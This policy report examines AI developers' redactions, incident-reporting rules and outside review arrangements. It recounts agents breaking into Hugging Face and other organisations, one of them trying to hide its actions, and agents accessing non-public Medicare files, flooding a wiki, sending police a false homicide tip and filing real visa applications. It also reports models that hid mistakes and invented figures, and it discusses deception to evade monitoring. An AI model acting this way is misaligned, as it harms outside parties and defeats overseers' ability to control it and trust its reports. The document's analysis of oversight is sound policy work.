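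The public gains something from AB 2013, but not much. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained Grok on one of her drawings. A summary might name a source and a collection period for her to check, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works. CAIDP, which supports California in the case, adds in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that outsiders need some disclosure to tell whether a developer has removed data that could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They could learn from a high-level summary that the developer filtered its data, but probably not whether the filter worked.

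If xAI wins on its property claim, states will be wary of narrowing the trade-secret exceptions in their safety laws. If it loses, a rule like Hattingh's would look legally safer, particularly because the public has a stronger interest in learning about catastrophic risks than about most datasets.

### What officials must keep to themselves

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who helps apply the act to keep what they learn confidential, including documents that developers give them but withhold from the public. The duty covers trade secrets and source code in particular. Officials may request only data strictly necessary for their work, and they must protect it against hackers.

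An official who reads that Larch's model took control of 14 simulated plants can therefore question Larch about it, and the Commission can order its own evaluation or require Larch to reduce the risk. But the official can't publish the score just because she thinks people ought to know it. The act still allows the authorities to issue warnings, so the Commission could alert water companies to a danger.

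A member of the public could request Larch's report under the EU's general law on access to documents. The Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure. A journalist could argue that the safety of the water supply is such an interest, but would have to make that case without having read the report.

This duty probably makes developers more candid, since a company would put less in a report it expected to appear in the newspapers. But outsiders have to trust the AI Office's judgement. If the office read the score and wrongly decided that Larch's safeguards were adequate, independent experts would lack the evidence to correct it.

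American officials receive less information, and the public is even less likely to see it. Developers send all three states summaries of risks from internal use. The states exempt these summaries from public records laws, with no override for the public interest. New York's office can share the summaries with other government bodies, but they remain exempt there. Illinois also exempts the auditor's notes and working papers if officials obtain them.

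No regulator appears to have publicly penalised a developer over a redaction under any of the four regimes by early December 2026. New York's and Illinois's acts had not yet taken effect, and the Commission had gained the power to impose fines only four months earlier. California's act had applied for eleven months, but it does not require any official to compare a redacted document with the original, so an improper redaction could easily have gone unnoticed.

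## Reporting AI incidents by choice and by law

Incident reports describe what went wrong or nearly did, whereas the safety frameworks and risk assessments that developers redact mostly describe what could go wrong. Several jurisdictions already require developers to report serious incidents to officials. Yet according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the think tank GovAI, the public learned of recent serious incidents only from AI companies, the companies their agents had broken into, independent researchers and government testers.

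### How long the public waited

In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents wrote thousands of posts on a dormant German wiki. In June, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, hundreds of other OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face.

Anthropic's models broke into three organisations' computer systems during tests. They also sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a homicide, and filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's live website instead of filling in a practice form. Google and Meta have acknowledged incidents of their own.

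| Case | Event | Developer knew | Affected party knew | Public knew | Who told the public first | Event to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July | 16 July | Hugging Face | 3–5 days |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June | August | 10 September | By 24 September | — | About 3–4 months |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | Spring | Before September | — | 4 September | Outside researchers | About 3–6 months |
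| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | — | — | 30 July | Anthropic | 3–4 months for the earliest |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | July | Late September | Early October | By 9 October | Anthropic | About 2–3 months |
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | May and August | — | — | October | Anthropic | 4–5 months for the earliest |
| Gemini case (Google) | — | — | — | July or later | Google | — |
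| Meta's case | — | — | — | By mid-September | Meta | Months |

The public learned of the attack on Hugging Face quickly because Hugging Face noticed and announced it. OpenAI took another four days to work out that its own agents were responsible. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) says OpenAI realised this only after Hugging Face had gone public and told the police.

The Medicare case was slower at every stage. OpenAI discovered the access one to three months after it happened, then took 10 to 40 days to tell the Australian government. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports that the company emailed the warning to a public mailbox. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, conceded that the company should have been much faster.

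*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the Philadelphia case, in which about two months passed before Anthropic noticed the tip and another week or two before it told the police. A legal deadline would have shortened only the second delay, because deadlines usually start when the company becomes aware of an incident. Reducing the total delay by much would have required better monitoring.

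OpenAI knew about the wiki posts and decided not to disclose them. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged the episode the day after the researchers published. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* notes that the company had also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after others had reported it. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI likewise reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

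The table leaves out incidents that nobody has reported, which makes the delays look shorter than they are. Suppose companies disclose half their incidents after three months and the other half after two years. Anyone who looked only at the known cases at the end of the first year would find an average delay of three months.

### OpenAI's disclosure process

OpenAI said it had stayed silent about the wiki because the posts did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It then promised criteria for such cases, and published them on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc. It had often waited to report several incidents together, or had added them to the system card for a new model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

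Under the new process, any employee can flag a suspected case of misalignment. Senior safety and alignment staff decide whether to investigate and whether the public should hear about it. They put each case on one of three tracks:

| Track | Kind of case | Time to publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
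| Larger investigation | Complex, usually involving third parties | No fixed limit |

OpenAI's published incident reports cover what happened, any harm and how the company discovered the incident. Fried and Sabin (2026) add in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company may issue a first notice before an investigation ends, though security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details. If managers overrule an employee's request to disclose an incident, the employee can take the request to senior leadership.

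This is an improvement if OpenAI keeps to it. With the framework, the company released six reports about models that hid mistakes, invented figures and put files on the public internet without permission. The earliest case dated from October 2025, more than ten months before the public learned of it.

The process still depends heavily on OpenAI's judgement. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* quotes a broad definition of misalignment as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Read literally, this includes a chatbot that ignores a request to be brief. OpenAI can't report every such lapse, so its staff have to choose which ones to publish. The company says it favours transparency when it is unsure how significant a case is, and that it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers and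 regulators. Until it does, an outsider can't easily show that OpenAI should have published a particular case.

The fixed deadlines also apply mainly to incidents that affected nobody outside the company. OpenAI says the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the slow track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The Medicare case probably would have too. The delay can be reasonable, since a victim may need time to secure its systems and may not want publicity. But outsiders have the most at stake in these cases. The deadlines are more useful for internal incidents, which nobody else is likely to discover.

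OpenAI hasn't accepted a deadline for telling victims about incidents, or for telling the public. In October Singapore's government asked AI companies to share details of incidents immediately. Lehane promised that OpenAI would alert affected organisations as soon as it was confident that it had identified an incident, and said governments could set their own time limits. He said some governments want a thorough analysis while others want to know at once. A quick warning followed by a full report could satisfy both, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act takes this approach to software flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

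### Tens of thousands of incidents

Ten days after OpenAI published its six reports, Mills reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The figure came from unnamed sources, and Mother Jones repeated it from Mills's article.

The sources loosely defined an incident as a case in which a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. They also counted failed attempts and tests in which staff were trying to make a model misbehave. Most of the incidents had caused no known real-world harm, but the sources thought the total number of incidents could grow well beyond tens of thousands.

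Companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces a large count. A company that ran 500,000 tests and found a problem in 4 per cent of them would have 20,000 incidents, perhaps all in the laboratory. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gives a rate of 1.5 per cent for one kind of misbehaviour. That rate comes from tests where the model could complete the task only by misbehaving, so it is not an estimate for ordinary use.

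The claim is therefore weak evidence about danger, but it shows how much the definition of a reportable incident matters. If a law required a report on each of 20,000 incidents a year, the receiving office would get about 80 reports every working day. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) lists how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

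### What the law counts as an incident

California avoided a flood of reports by defining a critical safety incident very narrowly. SB 53 has four categories:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
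4. A model uses deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

New York's rewritten RAISE Act closely follows this list but shortens the deadline. Illinois's act has similar requirements, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident, and the EU voluntary code that OpenAI signed sets more specific deadlines.

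| | What developers report | Deadline | Recipient | Is the report public? | Would Hugging Face qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The four categories above | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an authority such as the police | No, but the office will publish an anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | State officials said no |
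| New York RAISE Act | Nearly the same | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | No | Probably not, and the act takes effect only in 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No | Arguable |
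| EU code of practice | The same, with a specific deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The same | No | Probably yes |

The Hugging Face attack clearly falls outside California's first three categories, because it injured nobody and did far less harm than the act treats as catastrophic. It comes closer to the fourth, because the Korea Times says the agent tried to hide its actions, and OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability, not deception. But someone would still have to judge that the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California officials said the incident did not meet the threshold. According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Scott Wiener, who wrote the act, called this gap in the law a mistake.

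Legislators had considered a wider definition. Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered incidents in which a model acted on its own, without a user's request, if this demonstrably raised the risk of very serious harm. The first version of New York's act had a similar clause. Either clause would have given officials a better argument for demanding a report on the Hugging Face attack, though OpenAI could still have disputed how far the attack was evidence of greater dangers.

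In Europe, the attack fits the code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches. Developers must report these within five days of becoming aware of them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. If OpenAI became aware on 20 July, its report was due by 25 July. It is less clear whether the attack meets the AI Act's own definition. The agents reached a limited amount of private data, which might breach European data protection law, but they did not kill anyone or disrupt critical infrastructure. GovAI says OpenAI notified the EU authorities.

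OpenAI had argued that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web points out that OpenAI had signed a code containing one, but accepts that the wiki posts, which injured nobody and did little damage, fit none of the code's categories cleanly.

Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI now wants the state to widen its law so that developers watch models in training or evaluation for behaviour that could defeat another organisation's security and expose its confidential data. This would cover the Hugging Face incident and probably the Medicare portal one, but not the visa applications, the false police tip or the wiki posts, because none of these is known to have exposed confidential information.

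The broadest official definition of an AI incident comes from voluntary guidance on "super intelligence control incidents", which NIST, the NSA and the US civilian cybersecurity agency published in October. Hoefer explains that such an incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the rules or safeguards its operator set, whether or not anyone outside the company suffers. An attack in which a person tricks a model into misbehaving does not count. The guidance also covers near misses, events that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. The Hugging Face incident would easily qualify, and the visa applications probably would too.

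A White House task force had said a few days earlier that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process. But Congress had not passed a reporting law by late November, according to Tam's *United States*. Anthropic proposed one of the competing drafts. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says this draft would require the largest developers to report major incidents to the Commerce Department and would override some state laws on the subject. If Congress copied California's narrow definition into such a law, the states might lose the power to adopt a wider definition.

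### What pilots report

Aviation has had both voluntary and legally required reporting for half a century. In December 1974, a Trans World Airlines jet approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning pilots at other airlines.

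The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the following year. Many pilots distrusted it because the FAA could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had expertise in aviation but no power to punish pilots, took over receiving the reports.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System works as follows:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller or other aviation worker sends NASA an account of a mistake or hazard.
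2. NASA's analysts read it, and call the reporter if they need more detail.
3. NASA removes the names and returns the part of the form that identifies the reporter, stamped with a date. It keeps no copy of that part.
4. Analysts warn the FAA and others of urgent hazards, and add reports to a public database.
5. If the FAA later learns of the mistake in another way, the reporter can show the stamped slip and avoid a fine or suspension.

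The immunity applies only if the mistake was inadvertent, the pilot reported it within ten days, and the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The FAA can still record a violation, although it imposes no penalty. Accidents and crimes get no protection, and NASA passes reports of them to the authorities with the names attached.

NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976, with about 100,000 a year recently, and says it has never exposed a reporter's identity. The numbers show that people will file many reports of their own mistakes if they trust the recipient and gain something by it. They don't show how many accidents the system prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved over the same period. Because reporting is voluntary, they also can't show how common a mistake is. OpenAI gave the same caution about its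 six reports.

A separate rule requires airlines to notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately of accidents and certain serious incidents, even if they also report them to NASA. The board investigates these events and publishes its findings.

### What hospitals miss

American hospitals also had confidential reporting systems, but these were much less effective. Inspectors at the US Department of Health and Human Services randomly sampled 780 patients who had left hospital in October 2008 and were on Medicare, which mainly insures older people. Nurses and doctors read the patients' records and identified harm from their care, such as infections and bad reactions to drugs. The inspectors then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had recorded these events.

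They reported in 2012 that the systems had captured only an estimated 14 per cent of events. Hospital managers said that staff did not think they had to report 62 per cent of the events. Another 25 per cent were of a kind staff normally reported but had missed this time.

Legal requirements worked little better. About 60 per cent of the harmful events happened in states that required hospitals to report some kinds of harm, but only 12 per cent of all events met those states' criteria. Hospitals reported 1 per cent of all events, or about one in twelve of those the law covered. Most of the covered events that went unreported had never entered the hospitals' own systems, so the people responsible for telling the state probably didn't know about them.

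In a 2025 study of patients discharged in October 2018, the same inspectors found that hospitals still missed half of the harm. That may be progress, although the two studies may not be strictly comparable.

Aviation is probably different partly because a pilot who flies at the wrong altitude usually knows it at once and has a licence to protect. A nurse may regard an infection as an ordinary complication and gets little personal benefit from filling in a form. Promising confidentiality does not help staff recognise an event or give them time to report it.

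AI developers have an advantage here, because agents leave extensive logs. OpenAI found the Medicare access in a retrospective review of 50 petabytes of data, in which AI systems flagged material for people to examine. Like the inspectors' reading of medical records, and unlike a hospital's reporting system, such a review doesn't require anyone to notice the event when it happens. But it works only if the company keeps the logs and looks for the right things. GovAI proposes that regulators specify which data developers must preserve.

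### Why near misses need different rules

Suppose one of Larch's agents is about to delete a hospital's records when an engineer stops it, and perhaps five people know. The state would be very unlikely to find out if Larch hid this, so even a large fine would do little to deter Larch from hiding it. Larch also has a reason not to report candidly, because a customer's lawyers might obtain the report. A duty to report near misses is therefore hard to enforce, and even with one, officials would depend largely on companies' goodwill.

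If the agent had deleted the records and patients had suffered, the hospital, its doctors and probably the press would know that something had happened. A company that hid its role would be much more likely to be caught, so a penalty could deter companies from hiding theirs. The public also has a stronger claim to hear about serious harm, and the victims may be owed compensation.

The Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, reached a similar conclusion in its 1999 report *To Err Is Human*, which recommended mandatory reporting of deaths and serious injuries, and voluntary, confidential reporting of lesser events and near misses. The two systems can coexist as long as nobody can use voluntary reporting to escape the mandatory system. Aviation prevents this by excluding accidents and crimes from the immunity it gives people who report voluntarily.

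GovAI wants to make reports of near misses mandatory, but also to try out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly. That could work if companies reported mainly to get this protection. A duty to report would also give a company's safety staff a better argument when its lawyers preferred to say nothing.

The hardest question is what to protect. Hoefer notes that a useful report sets out what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it, which is also what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants to establish. For hospitals, a 2005 federal law keeps reports to approved safety organisations out of most lawsuits but leaves the patient's medical record available. Similarly, an AI incident report could be confidential while courts could still obtain the logs. Victims would lose some evidence, because the logs might not include an engineer's earlier warning about the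 problem.

Aviation's immunity also protects individuals, whereas the proposals for AI mainly concern companies. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, an employee might worry more about losing their job than about the company being fined. An AI reporting system would probably need to take reports directly from staff and keep their names from the employer.

It would also need a recipient that developers trust. The October guidance offers channels to NIST, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency. NIST most resembles NASA because it cannot penalise developers. Under the June order, the NSA's director decides which models count as covered frontier models, so a company might hesitate to tell the NSA how badly a new model had behaved.

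### What developers tell each other

A developer can also warn its rivals directly. The main channel for this is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in AI models and their safeguards, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

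This could prevent a failure like the one before the 1974 crash. Several companies train agents in similar ways and test them in similar environments, so a near miss at one may be a sign of trouble at the others. Members can speak more freely than in public, and rivals can act on technical details that most readers couldn't use.

However, the agreement is voluntary, and outsiders can't judge how much the members share because the exchanges are confidential. A company may hold back a lesson that gives it an advantage, such as a cheaper way to monitor agents. Developers outside the forum, some of whom also train capable agents, don't receive the warnings. GovAI notes that the rules in Europe don't require developers to routinely share lessons from incidents with the rest of the industry.

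Anyone can read a public report, so it can prompt other companies to search their own records. Anthropic disclosed its three break-ins ten days after OpenAI had linked its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI found the Medicare access in a review that followed that attack. Both companies might have found these cases anyway, but the Medicare access had gone unnoticed since June.

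## Checking whether withholding is justified

The public can't judge whether a secret deserves protection without seeing it. Google's zero-knowledge proof and Anthropic's hashes could not show that there was a good reason to hide anything. To check the reason, someone has to read the withheld material and report on the decision to withhold it without revealing what they read. Governments have checked classified documents this way for decades, and a few AI developers have recently begun to let outsiders check the material they withhold.

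### How METR reviewed Anthropic's redactions

In August 2025 Anthropic gave METR two drafts of a report on its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. One was complete and the other showed the cuts that Anthropic planned to make before publication. The report argued that the models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic asked for public comments on four points:

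1. what kind of information it had removed, and how much
2. whether METR agreed with its stated reasons
3. whether the cuts struck a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency
4. whether anything it had removed affected METR's disagreements with the report

METR found that Anthropic's cuts were fairly small. They covered details such as how Anthropic filters its training data and how its models differ from one generation to the next. METR agreed with Anthropic that the cuts prevented misuse or protected commercially sensitive information. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each cut where it occurred, so readers could trust that the other passages were complete.

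The fourth point is especially useful because a reasonable cut can still leave the public unable to check the argument. METR said that only two of Anthropic's cuts mattered to its own assessment. These were an estimate of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, the published report said that METR had seen this information, so readers knew which parts of the argument they had to rely on METR for.

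METR's questions also led Anthropic to find a mistake and revise parts of the report. Anthropic had first said that its training put negligible pressure on the models' chain of thought. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to hide its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. METR couldn't have found this mistake by comparing the two drafts.

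The review also had weaknesses. METR could not directly verify the computing estimate. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's written answers, but managed only one interview before publishing. Its non-disclosure agreement also let Anthropic read the review before publication. Anthropic changed nothing, and METR understood that the company was only checking for confidential information, but that understanding was informal.

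METR again received an unredacted text for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6. Its next review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), covered a section on AI that automates research and said less about secrecy. METR saw five passages that Anthropic left out of the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. However, the review says that Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on specific redactions, and that METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to omit evidence. METR still published its finding that the section did not adequately support its own conclusion.

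Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, provides for outside review of its risk reports in some circumstances. Under the version that took effect in February 2026, reviewers get an unredacted or minimally redacted text, but Anthropic chooses the reviewers and decides how much redaction counts as minimal. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, can also request a review. The blogger Zvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 report. METR reviewed two sections of that report anyway, as its *Updates* shows.

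Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the EU's code of practice calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. They also find that evaluators often get too little access, information and time to be rigorous.

### Reviewers inside the company

A reviewer who reads only what the company sends can miss what the company leaves out. Several developers therefore let reviewers work with their internal systems in 2026, on terms that differed greatly between developers.

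The broadest exercise covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and information about how it used and monitored them. The companies could not veto the public report, but they could remove non-public information about themselves. They could also leave at any point before approving the use of their information, and METR would not tell anyone, so readers cannot know whether another company joined and then quit because it disliked the findings.

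METR is unusually open about these limits in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also says that its need to stay on good terms with the companies influenced which redactions it challenged. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

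On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's staff may talk to the METR employees as they would to colleagues working on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require cuts in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say whether it thinks a cut was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

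According to Mint, Anthropic excluded architecture because it thought the risk of a leak was high. As a result, METR cannot examine the kind of design choice that caused the dispute over Astra. In a 2025 checklist, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that its model did not do an especially large amount of computation between one readable token and the next. Asking this again would partly make up for the exclusion, but METR would have trouble checking the answer.

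OpenAI tried a more restrictive arrangement between 21 July and 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test its system for monitoring AI agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two groups could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, and that they said they expected more transparency in future.

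In September Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, but many researchers thought these fell well short of the promise. Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, though only with selected models and data. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complained in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

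Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's publication terms, which are better than the summer pilot's. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a cut affects its conclusions. It can't publish something an OpenAI employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm it.

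| Arrangement | What reviewers can see | Who controls publication | Can they tell readers about cuts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic, 2025 | Full report, some internal documents, answers to questions | METR, after Anthropic checks the text | Yes, and whether the cuts were justified |
| METR's review of four companies, early 2026 | Internal models and information about their use | METR, but each company approves the use of its own information | Yes, but METR did so only for highly relevant cuts |
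| OpenAI's pilot, summer 2026 | Code, documents and some technical staff | OpenAI could redact the summary | Not independently |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see, with the three exceptions | METR, but Anthropic can require cuts in set categories | Yes, and whether the cuts were justified |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, data and staff | Apollo, but OpenAI can ask for confidential information to stay out | Yes, and how the cuts affect its conclusions |

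A company gives up very little by letting a reviewer disclose that findings were cut from a report. The reviewer might write, "OpenAI removed two findings about monitoring, and we think one of the cuts was unjustified." That wouldn't help a rival or an attacker, but readers would know that the published account was incomplete. If the reviewer can't disclose cuts, having their name on a heavily edited report can make it look more trustworthy than it is.

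Narrow assignments can also hide problems. Transluce's first assessment lasts only six weeks and covers OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce can't publish its results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to Zvi. He adds that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Investigators with a broad assignment still need enough time. METR's investigators spent six days on site after the Hugging Face attack and had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The investigators warned that these agents had significantly worse judgement than human researchers.

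Reviewers are less likely to hold back if the company they review doesn't pay them. METR says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models and computing credits. In August it reported about $71 million in funding commitments over the previous six months. Goodfire is closer to a supplier, since the main audience for its findings is OpenAI's own researchers. But METR isn't fully independent either, because it still needs companies to give it access.

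Companies also take a risk when they give reviewers access. They worry that a reviewer will take secrets to a rival, and a small nonprofit may be easier to break into than a large company. METR disclosed two security incidents in August, though it believed the attackers had not reached anything sensitive.

### Auditors under the White House accord

The White House accord of 29 September made outside checking a general promise. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to four layers of oversight. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists these as internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor and an independent committee of the board.

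The auditor assesses whether a company's controls and monitoring work, not whether the company is right to keep something secret. An auditor could approve Larch's controls while Larch hid the attack on water plants from everyone else. The auditor's reports go to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a method, so each company can choose an auditor that suits it.

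On 3 December the companies met officials and set dates, according to CNA (2026):

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce its controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place. It "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting by then to review its compliance.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. If a company misses a deadline, the government can complain but can't fine it under the accord. A company that falsely told customers it had passed an audit would face more legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims. That risk gives companies a reason to say little about their audits.

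The accord has still had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI cited it when announcing its four assessors. Illinois will legally require yearly audits from 2028, and California passed laws in October creating a process for validating AI auditors.

A state can also get withheld material by suing. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. In a lawsuit, the state can demand internal documents, and a judge decides which stay sealed. But lawsuits are slow, and the state has to suspect wrongdoing before it can bring one.

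### How the US government checks its own secrets

The Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, oversees classification across the US government. Its staff can read classified documents and publish their overall findings. If the director decides that an agency has classified information in violation of the rules, the director can order the agency to declassify it. The agency can appeal to the president, and the information stays secret during the appeal.

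Agencies had withdrawn more than 25,000 records from public shelves at the National Archives, claiming that they contained classified information. In 2006 the office checked 1,353 of them and found that 24 per cent clearly should not have been classified and another 12 per cent were questionable. The CIA had withdrawn some harmless records to disguise which ones it was trying to protect.

This audit was persuasive because the office examined the records itself, rather than leaving that to the agencies, and published the error rate without revealing what the records contained. However, the office is small, and agencies made tens of millions of classification decisions a year in the 2010s. The Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010 required agencies' own inspectors general to carry out similar checks. Inspectors general have some independence from their agencies, but they mostly make recommendations.

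Anyone can also ask an agency to declassify a particular document. If the agency refuses, and refuses again on appeal, the requester can go to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. Its members are senior officials from the National Archives and the main departments that handle secrets. They read the full document and vote. An agency head who loses can appeal to the president.

According to the oversight office's annual reports, the panel released some or all of the disputed text in roughly 70 per cent of the documents it ruled on in its first two decades. An agency had already reviewed each of these documents twice. This suggests that agencies tend to be too cautious about their own secrets, since officials with the same clearances but no stake in the document often disagreed with their decisions to withhold text.

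If a panel reverses 70 per cent of the secrecy decisions it reviews, that doesn't mean 70 per cent of classified information should be public, because historians and journalists can guess which refusals are unreasonable and appeal those more often. Suppose an agency has 1,000 secret documents and has wrongly classified 100 of them. Historians and journalists appeal for the release of 50 of those 100 and 20 of the other 900. If the panel judges every case correctly, it will reverse 50 of 70 decisions, or 71 per cent, although the agency was wrong about only 10 per cent of its documents.

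Requesters also tend to ask for old documents, which are usually less sensitive than new ones, and a partial reversal may release only a single paragraph. But appeals can also understate unjustified secrecy, and may miss the worst of it, because nobody appeals over a document they don't know exists. Appeals often take years, so the panel is of little use when people need information quickly.

A court can also review a refusal to disclose information. For instance, a judge in the lawsuit over the White House's testing framework could read the withheld pages in private. However, American judges usually defer to officials on whether disclosure would harm national security.

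### What a sample of redactions can show

A reviewer could audit an AI developer's redactions in the same way as the withdrawn records. Suppose Larch has made 200 redactions in its safety documents. The reviewer picks 20 at random, reads the missing text and decides that three were unjustified. The best estimate is then that 30 of the 200 redactions (15 per cent) are unjustified.

With such a small sample, the estimate is very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 8 to 73 unjustified redactions, or 4 to about 37 per cent. The reviewer can be confident that Larch made more than the three mistakes in the sample, but can't tell whether the problem is minor or widespread. If the reviewer read 100 redactions and found 15 unjustified, the range would narrow to roughly 10 to 20 per cent.

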